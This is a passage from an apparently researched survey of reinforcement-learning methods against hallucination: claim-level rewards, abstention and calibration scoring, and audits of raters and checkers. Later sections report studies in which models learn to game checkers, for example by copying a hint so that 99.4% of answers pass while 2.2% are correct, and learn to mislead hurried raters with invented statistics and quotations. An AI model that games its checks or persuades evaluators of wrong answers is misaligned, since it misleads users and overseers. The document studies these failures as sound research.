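Rewarding supported claims alone did not reduce wrong answers on either test. Adding that reward to the answer score improved the English result by three points, or nine questions, but worsened the Chinese result by 17 points, and the model refused less often in Chinese. The supported-claims reward gave the best results on two reasoning tests, so it may have uses other than preventing wrong answers.

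### Counting names instead of reading documents

Checking every sentence with a language model takes most of the training time. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this check with a count. Its method, CorVer, uses a small model (0.5 billion parameters) to pick out each sentence's subject and object, such as the chemist's name and "Wageningen". Software then looks up how often the two occur close together in Wikipedia.

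| Times the words occur together | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand to test whether such counts predict accuracy. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The count is therefore useful on average but often wrong in individual cases. CorVer discards the verb, so "She earned her doctorate at Wageningen" and "She was expelled from Wageningen" get the same reward. If Wikipedia has no page about the chemist, CorVer will probably penalize naming her real university as heavily as naming an invented one.

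An exact test of the final answer corrects for some of these mistakes. Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on five sets of factual questions was 30.3% before training. Training raised it to about 32.5% with either the counts or the answer score alone, and to 37.7% with both. All six models tested improved on all five sets.

Training two Qwen models with CorVer took under two hours on average, compared with ten hours for FSPO and 16 for KnowRL, and CorVer's accuracy was higher. Part of that accuracy advantage comes from counting refusals as failures, because KnowRL was designed to encourage refusals.

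CorVer penalizes refusals as much as wrong answers, so it doesn't train a model to decline questions it can't answer. After training, Qwen3-8B answered 4.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 3.0%. The other responses could be wrong answers or refusals, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether wrong answers became more or less common. CorVer's gains were largest for the most popular quarter of subjects, averaging 12.3 points against 7.0 for the least popular quarter, but models already make fewer errors on popular subjects.

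### Matching the reward to the words of a claim

FSPO gives every word in a sentence the same advantage, even if the sentence contains a correct birth year and a wrong university. In FARCA, Xie and colleagues' method, GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and marks which words each claim came from. A small checker then scores each claim from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported).

FARCA also estimates how far to trust each score. It removes the sentence of evidence most similar to the claim and runs the checker again. If the score changes a lot, the checker was probably relying on that evidence. If it hardly changes, the checker may have been guessing from the wording. The size of the change sets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the words of the claim get

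new advantage = (1 − w)·A + w·r·|A|

where A is the advantage of the whole answer and r the score of the claim. Say a biography has an advantage of 1 and the checker gives the university claim −0.8. If removing the evidence moves that score to 0, then w is 0.96 and the new advantage is −0.73, so the false claim becomes less likely although the rest of the biography becomes more likely. If the score moves by only 0.02, then w is 0.33 and the advantage stays positive, at 0.40.

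On the four factual tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 17.9 before training, 23.2 after training with answer scores alone and 25.4 with FARCA. The corresponding averages for Llama-3.2-3B were 13.5, 18.0 and 20.6. Most of the improvement (about 70% for Qwen and a little under two thirds for Llama) came from the answer scores, which use an exact test on factual questions, and the elaborate checker added two to three points. Spreading the reward over whole sentences, or trusting every score fully, each lowered the Qwen average by about one point.

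### Rewards from a model's own activations

As a model writes, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to read a property from them, such as whether a claim is likely to be false. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

One pair of probes finds claims in an answer and flags the doubtful ones. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each flagged claim. A second pair estimates whether the withdrawal or correction is good, and that estimate is part of the reward. During training these probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

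The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. Training alone reduced false claims in the model's ordinary answers by 10%. Fixing or withdrawing flagged claims added 13 points, and placing these corrections in the answer as the model wrote it added another 35, because the text that followed became more accurate. The full system also generated 32 candidates for each correction and chose the best. With the same monitoring but no training, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims.

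The probes caught 56% of false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly withdrew 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%. Its ordinary answers contained about 63 claims both before and after training, so it did not achieve this by saying less in them.

When the model had to rate its own corrections in words, it chose good ones much less often than the probes did. This fits the theory that a model can hold information about a fact without being able to state it. But the probes learned to recognize errors from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had searched the web, so the expensive checking happened once, before training. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps then cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout. Gemini also graded the final results, with much the same instructions it had used to label the training data.

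### All-or-nothing, graded and sentence-level rewards

Five of the twenty claims in the chemist's biography are false, so a graded reward gives it 0.75. A sentence-level reward rewards the accurate sentences and penalizes the others. An all-or-nothing reward gives the biography 0 if the checker finds one contradiction, the same score as an entirely false biography.

All-or-nothing rewards work only if the model sometimes gets everything right. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing the check, independently of the others, an answer with twenty claims passes 36% of the time and one with ten claims passes 60% of the time, so the reward favours shorter answers. If each claim has only a 75% chance, an answer with twenty claims passes 0.3% of the time, and the model learns nothing from nearly every group of answers because all the rewards in it are zero. Counting only contradicted claims as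 failures makes the reward workable, because most unsupported claims are not contradicted by any document.

Graded rewards avoid this problem, since almost any two answers get different scores. But those differences come partly from the checker's bias toward certain styles and from true but irrelevant statements, which are an easy way to raise a score. A graded reward without some measure of relevance seems a poor choice for long answers.

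The best direct evidence for sentence-level rewards comes from CorVer. Llama's accuracy was 37.7% when Fan and colleagues rewarded each sentence separately, and 35.5% when they averaged the same counts over the whole response. Sentence-level rewards have mostly been tested on the reasoning behind short answers, where the final answer can also be scored with an exact test. All-or-nothing rewards have done best on long answers, which have no such test.

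These rankings may change with the model and the training budget. Amatya and colleagues retested five published methods, and none brought a substantial improvement. The methods that add a checker to an exact test still need questions with reference answers, which somebody has to write or collect for each new subject.

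## Training experiments that reward admitting ignorance

In the KnowRL experiment, most of the drop in wrong answers came from a scoring rule that gave the model more points for declining a question than for getting it wrong. Other researchers have built training methods around such rules. For short questions, these methods need only reference answers and a score for "I don't know", with no need for documents or for splitting answers into claims.

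### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a soil chemist earned her doctorate at Wageningen, and every other university is less likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, naming Wageningen scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%. A 2025 OpenAI paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

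The paper proposes an alternative in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). At 60% confidence, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer.

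Any set of three scores implies a threshold of (abstention − wrong)/(right − wrong). The table compares KnowRL's rule with those in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Rule | Right | Abstention | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
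| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| OpenAI's rule with t = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

### TruthRL

TruthRL uses GRPO, which makes a response more likely if it scores above the average of the model's responses to the same question, and less likely if it scores below. An abstention scores 0, so it becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones and less likely in the opposite case. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone having to label them.

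Wei and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieved documents. A larger Llama model compared the answers with reference answers. These are the results for Llama on CRAG:

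| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No | Accuracy only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| No | TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With documents, wrong answers fell by 24.1 percentage points. Right answers rose by 7.8 points and abstentions by 16.3, so about two thirds of the drop came from answering fewer questions. Without documents, right answers fell slightly, so the whole drop in wrong answers came from abstentions. This suggests that the model learned to use documents better but did not learn new facts. TruthRL with documents produced 3.7 points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than accuracy-only training.

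On average over the four benchmarks, wrong answers for Qwen with documents fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, while right answers fell from 38.6% to 37.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention scores of −0.5 and 0.5, which move the confidence threshold for answering to 25% and 75%. Given documents, Llama got 57.7% of CRAG questions right and 26.9% wrong when trained with −0.5, and 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong when trained with 0.5. Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of 0 works best, but they measure performance as right answers minus wrong answers, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 scores highest, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The best training score therefore depends on how much users lose from a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*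 (2026) likewise found that the abstention score controls this trade-off, and that moderate scores could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### When a model stops answering

The method also depends on accurate grading. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A likely reason is that such a check rejects right answers in unexpected wording, and if this happens often, abstaining becomes the best policy. For example, the model answered "0" where the reference answer said that the singer Lizzo "has never won" a certain Grammy.

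Once a model abstains in all its answers to a question, it is hard for it to recover, because the answers earn the same reward and GRPO learns from differences in reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for refusing that equals one minus the estimated chance of success, minus a penalty to keep them from collapsing into refusals.

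### Refusing unanswerable questions

Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, trained two small models on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and on mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no answer. After training, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, recognized 74.2% of unanswerable mathematics problems in a separate test, up from 5.5%. A model that refused every problem would score 100% on that test, so the results on answerable questions matter more.

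| Model | Test | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 33.7%, 45.4% | 65.9%, 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 2.7%, 1.8% | 70.6%, 13.0% |
| MiMo-7B | TriviaQA | 36.5%, 45.9% | 61.5%, 27.9% |
| MiMo-7B | SimpleQA | 1.9%, 2.2% | 51.1%, 14.2% |

On TriviaQA, the models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On SimpleQA, whose questions are more obscure, the number of right answers barely changed, and nearly all the improvement came from not answering. A 10% threshold should produce this result, since the models were right on fewer than 3% of SimpleQA questions to begin with.

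The models learned to be cautious faster than they learned to answer correctly. In the first 40 steps of MiMo's training, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply while right answers hardly increased. Right answers rose only after wrong answers had levelled off.

### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

A model that is 60% sure where the chemist studied has some useful information, which "I don't know" withholds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer every question and state its confidence as a number. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

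c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. Without the first c in the formula, it could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other penalties can favor deliberately wrong answers even with that term. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer gets 0.

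Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
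|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for accuracy was right 63% of the time, and its calibration error of 0.37 means it claimed almost complete certainty throughout. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little change in accuracy, so it became easier to tell when to trust an answer.

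A developer could use these confidence scores to hide answers below any chosen threshold, and change it later without retraining. This would be riskier on unfamiliar subjects. With an error of 0.21, an answer stated at 80% confidence would pass a 75% threshold but might be right only 59% of the time. Wei and colleagues add that a model that always answers will still state falsehoods about things it doesn't know, however good its confidence scores are.

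### New subjects, new prompts and long answers

Training Llama with TruthRL only on CRAG, with documents, also reduced its wrong answers on other factual tests. They fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on Natural Questions, from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA and from 73.0% to 15.9% on MuSiQue. On school mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. A model trained by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times did much worse, abstaining on 91.3% of the mathematics problems even though the original model could solve most of them.

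A model trained to admit ignorance may do so only when the prompt tells it to. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's score on unanswerable questions fell to zero. TruthRL's test prompts also contained such an instruction, so its results don't show whether the model would abstain without one. A product's developer can easily work around this by including the instruction in every conversation, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

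Long answers are harder, because a good biography would leave out the chemist's university if the model was unsure of it and keep the rest. The trained Qwen3-4B instead declined about 30% of biography requests. Across 100 biography prompts, its average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0, but the share supported rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, so supported claims per answer rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. For MiMo, supported claims per answer fell from about 3.8 to 3.1. On a broader set of long questions, Qwen's supported claims per answer fell from about 20 to 14. Both models were also trained with a separate all-or-nothing reward for long answers, which may have taught them to refuse, so these results can't show that caution learned on short questions carried over.

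### The proposal to regrade benchmarks

Developers will be slow to adopt training methods that encourage abstention if they choose models by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored, including prominent ones such as the programming test SWE-bench. Each question would state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an "open rubric". They argue that separate tests for factual errors have too little influence on their own. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says the test grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but Kalai and colleagues note that people often report only its accuracy.

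A test of the proposal compared how four models did on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with and without a consistency check. In the check, a model answers each question twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
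| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score under the stated penalty. It also raised scores when the penalty applied but the question did not mention it, so the penalty itself creates most of the incentive. Stating the penalty still helped the models adjust. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. However, with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

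*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also recommends stating thresholds, but its formula for partial credit gives full marks to a model that abstains while declaring 100% confidence. A model could therefore get a perfect score without answering anything.

### Would users accept it?

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing asks what would happen if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of queries, a figure he calls conservative. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, so companies' incentives conflict with reducing errors. The OpenAI paper's theorem does not predict how often a released product would abstain, but 30% is plausible for difficult factual questions, since TruthRL's Llama model abstained on 24% of CRAG questions with documents and 45% without.

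There is little direct evidence on whether users would accept a more cautious model. In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), several participants asked for confidence scores and 16% recommended clear warnings about uncertainty. But people may ask for warnings and still prefer a chatbot that sounds sure. None of the training experiments above tested whether users would keep using the more cautious model.

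One possible solution is to let users set the confidence threshold for answering. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level t and an abstention scores 2t − 1. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above t. Someone playing a quiz could set a low threshold and a pharmacist a high one. However, Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in practice.

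Xing also objects that estimating confidence takes more computation than guessing, however cheap hardware becomes. This is true of RLCR, but the extra computation can be small. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the full method produced 249 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, compared with 92 for the model trained only for accuracy. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model not to write out an analysis of its uncertainty, it used 113 tokens, and its calibration error was still 0.09. TruthRL needs no separate confidence estimate, while the consistency check roughly triples the number of model calls.

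### The work that remains

People still have to supply questions with reference answers, though software can do some of the other work. TruthRL's grader is instructed to treat every reference answer as correct, so it would penalize a correct answer if the reference were outdated. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question to identify which questions the model could not answer. This made TruthRL slightly worse, probably because the model's knowledge changed during training.

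Someone also has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which depends on how the model will be used. A developer moving from chemists' biographies to drug interactions might be able to reuse the caution the model learned in training, but would need to require more confidence before it answers. Pharmacists would also have to write or check enough reference answers to show that the model's confidence was still reliable in the new subject.

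## Audits of human raters and automatic checkers

Every training method described so far treats some judge's judgements as correct, whether the judge is a rater, a checker or the author of a reference answer. Researchers audit a judge by having the same answers judged again, more slowly and carefully, and comparing the results. The second judgement can also be wrong, so an audit measures how often the two disagree rather than how often the first judge is wrong.

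### Confident wording hides errors from raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors raters find in it. They gave five language models hidden instructions, such as to answer authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table leaves out refusals.

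| Instruction about tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the three styles in opposite orders. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have chosen the confident style, which had the most errors. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

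Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But judging by their pay, they typically spent under three minutes checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Their general impression of an answer also affected their judgement. They marked more factual errors in an answer when it belonged to a different question, although the mismatch made it no less true.

Other crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score, and these scores rose with perceived confidence (a correlation of 0.68). Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A preference model trained on such scores would probably learn to reward confident answers and penalize "I don't know".

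### Training on the approval of people who can't check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training on this kind of approval changes a model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another model of the same size to write programs. A preference model provided the reward for the story task. The reward for programs depended on the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

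Freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, which was not enough time to read the story. Students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, preference model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

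The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first setting, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, worse than chance. The model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented statistics.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in that paper's experiment. The preference models never saw the stories, and training cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became impossible to answer. The model could therefore learn to sound correct but could hardly learn to answer correctly. When the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and made a few smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people, so it is unknown whether the corrected model would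 still mislead anyone.

Given this critique, the figures in the table are poor evidence about ordinary training on human feedback. They do support the narrower point that training rewards persuasion when the judge cannot check the answer. WebGPT and GopherCite showed raters quotations so that they could check. This works only if the quotations are real, and the model trained by Wen and colleagues sometimes made up quotations.

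### Specialists in their own field

Newer audits test specialists instead of crowdworkers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on questions the specialists had proposed. The organizers already knew whether 143 of the claims were correct. Of these, 120 contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim, so most of their mistakes must have been accepting false claims.

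The specialists did much better when they reviewed the verdicts of AI checkers. They saw each checker's evidence and decided whether to change their own labels. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, their accuracy was 90.9%. They switched their label in 80% of the cases where the checker was right and they were wrong, and kept it in 83% of the cases where they were right and the checker was wrong. Part of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again. The three review rounds took about a third of the specialists' total time, because they reviewed only the disagreements.

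### SAFE and what later audits found

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) is one of the best-known automatic checkers. Jerry Wei and other researchers at Google introduced it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Like FActScore, it splits a long answer into single facts, checks each one and combines the verdicts into a score, but it searches Google instead of Wikipedia. For each fact, a language model writes queries, reads the short extracts in the results and can search again before it decides whether the results support the fact.

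Ratings from SAFE, an automatic checker, matched those of human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. The raters had checked the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, which probably explains part of its advantage. SAFE cost about 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for a human rater.

*ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors, including VeriFastScore and FaStFact. VeriFastScore trains one small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass. FaStFact reduces unnecessary searches and reads longer passages instead of short extracts.

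SAFE did much worse on the specialists' research reports. Huang and colleagues tested it and other checkers, all using GPT-4.1, on 621 claims.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it approved | Share of its approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval, the study's own checker | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

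About 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have scored higher than SAFE. Evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper, so a search extract of a few lines can miss it. GPT-Researcher had the opposite fault and accepted claims when the evidence only covered the same topic. DeepFact-Eval summarizes whole documents and then asks follow-up questions about details. The comparison is biased towards DeepFact-Eval because the specialists had revised the correct labels partly in response to its verdicts.

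News claims are hard for both people and software to check. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience labeled claims from chatbots' answers about politics. Their agreement was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They mostly agreed on the facts but differed on how strict to be, for example on whether the evidence showed that "most states" openly question the UN Security Council's legitimacy. Senior experts settled the disagreements.

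A checker built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with web access, matched the final labels on about 74% of some 300 claims. Approving every claim would have matched about 80%. Most of the checker's mistakes were rejections of claims that the specialists had accepted. In a separate review of over 200 such rejections, senior fact-checkers judged 60% correct or at least defensible. One rejected answer, for instance, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

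The audited claims must have been unusually hard, because the same checker rejected only 0.9% to 4.3% of four chatbots' claims in the full benchmark. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, but it is part of the checker, which may miss mistakes that GPT-5.5 tends to make.

SAFE, DeepFact and NewsBench all re-examined only the cases where the checker and the human raters disagreed. This can only raise the checker's score, because nobody rechecks the claims that both misjudged.

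### When the source is silent, outdated or wrong

A checker that reasons well can still mislabel a claim because of the source it searches. When a search finds nothing, SAFE and similar checkers often label the claim unsupported, even if it is true.

The source an automatic checker searches affects its count of unsupported claims more than its count of supported ones. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia. The number of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's count, compared with 0.82 for unsupported claims.

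Sources also go out of date. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) warns that mismatched dates in web evidence can significantly affect verdicts on time-sensitive claims. Checkers that rely on a model's memory can similarly keep accepting claims that are no longer true. Wilde and colleagues gave both the specialists and the checker the date of each answer so they could judge it by what was known at the time.

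Some systems check only whether a cited source supports the claim. Huang and colleagues object that the source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Their own checker searches the wider literature, but it can't settle a question if the literature doesn't cover it or is divided.

### Two checkers with the same error rate

An error rate alone does not predict what a model will learn from a checker. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and half of the answers in each group sound confident. Two checkers each misjudge 20% of all the answers. One makes its mistakes at random. The other always errs in favour of confident prose, approving 40% of the wrong answers that sound confident and rejecting 40% of the right answers that sound cautious. If approval earns 1 and rejection 0, the average rewards are:

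| Answer | Random mistakes | Mistakes in favour of confident prose |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Right and cautious | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong and cautious | 0.2 | 0 |

With either checker, right answers earn 0.6 more than wrong ones on average. The biased checker also gives confident answers 0.4 more. A model that doesn't know where the chemist studied can do little to make its answer right, but it can easily sound sure. Sounding sure raises the average reward for a wrong guess from 0 to 0.4 with the biased checker, but adds nothing with the checker that makes random mistakes.

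The biased checker also gets worse as the model changes. Once all the wrong answers sound confident, it approves 40% of them instead of 20%, so an audit done before training would underestimate this rate.

### Why scattered mistakes cancel

Three papers from autumn 2026 study what mistaken rewards do to training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why random mistakes do so little harm. If a checker flips each reward r (0 or 1) with probability ε, the expected reward is

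(1 − ε)·r + ε·(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·r

The kind of reinforcement learning described earlier subtracts the average reward of a group of answers, which cancels the constant ε. With 20% random mistakes, the expected change to the model has the same direction but is 0.6 times as large.

Individual mistakes still add noise, but each update to the model combines many questions. If 256 questions each push the model one unit in the same direction, the pushes add up to 256 units, whereas 256 mistakes that each push it one unit in unrelated directions add up to only about 16, the square root of 256. In these experiments, with ordinary batch sizes, a question's own reward caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question.

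Wilson and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They flipped some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that rejected the longest right answers and approved the shortest wrong ones. They then estimated how closely the direction of the expected change to the model matched the direction under correct rewards, on a scale from 1 (same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

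| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Estimates above 1 are due to sampling error. At 30%, the length rule pushed the model slightly away from the right direction, while random flips did not change the direction.

More natural biases did less damage. An off-the-shelf preference model scored 0.98, and a reward for the model's own confidence scored 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for answer length. These scores come from a single point in training, and a small bias can add up over many steps.

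Even scattered mistakes in the reward reduced how much a model improved over a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model without reference answers, by rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. The mistakes in this reward were scattered, and each update moved the model almost exactly in the right direction. On 500 test problems, the model's most common answer was right 74.7% of the time before training and 77.2% after it, compared with 84.5% after training with correct rewards.

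### How rewards rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that approves every right answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it approves and q the share of approved answers that are wrong. The reward depends only on p, while the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Correctness therefore falls, even as the reward rises, whenever

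p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

In the simplest form of reward exploitation, a model learns to give wrong answers that the checker approves. Two effects determine whether these answers become more common. First, training rewards them, and this effect is stronger the more common they already are. Second, changes that favour right answers over rejected ones may also make approved wrong answers either more or less likely.

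In a small simulation, the change in correctness depended on the share of approved answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. The model learned to copy the hint. After training, 99.4% of its answers passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct.

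No analysis of the training records could have identified which approved answers were wrong, because every reward and every change to the model would have been the same if different approved answers had been wrong. Identifying them requires outside information. When the researchers supplied true labels for a quarter of the approved answers and used those labels to make the wrong answers less likely, the model reached 95.2% correct.

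The same thing can happen when the model in training is a checker. Su, Hu and colleagues (*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, 2026) trained models to find passages in an answer that a source document does not support. A model earned the full reward for correctly reporting that an answer had no such passages, but only partial credit for marking a passage imprecisely. It learned to report too few errors. The researchers reduced the problem by halving the weight of the error-free examples.

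### When a cheap checker is good enough

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report results that seem at first to contradict these warnings. They trained Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, using language models to score the answers against experts' rubrics. They measured how well 12 selected checkers agreed with three leading models. Closer agreement did not reliably lead to a better model after training. Some of the best results came from Gemma 4 26B, which cost about 1% as much to run as the leading models.

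However, training with very weak checkers harmed the model, and so did training with one checker that agreed fairly well with the leading models. On hard medical questions, Gemma and the much smaller Qwen3 8B agreed with the leading models about equally well (F1 of about 0.76 for both). Training with Gemma gave one of the best results, but training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before. This could happen if Qwen's mistakes favoured a particular kind of answer, but Plesner and colleagues did not study which mistakes mattered.

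They also cite their own earlier programming experiment, in which random mistakes in up to 20% of rewards lowered performance by only about one point. The three papers are therefore compatible. The first two give direct evidence that scattered mistakes largely cancel out and that models learn mistakes that favour one kind of answer. The third is consistent with this but does not test it.

### Do these results carry over to facts?

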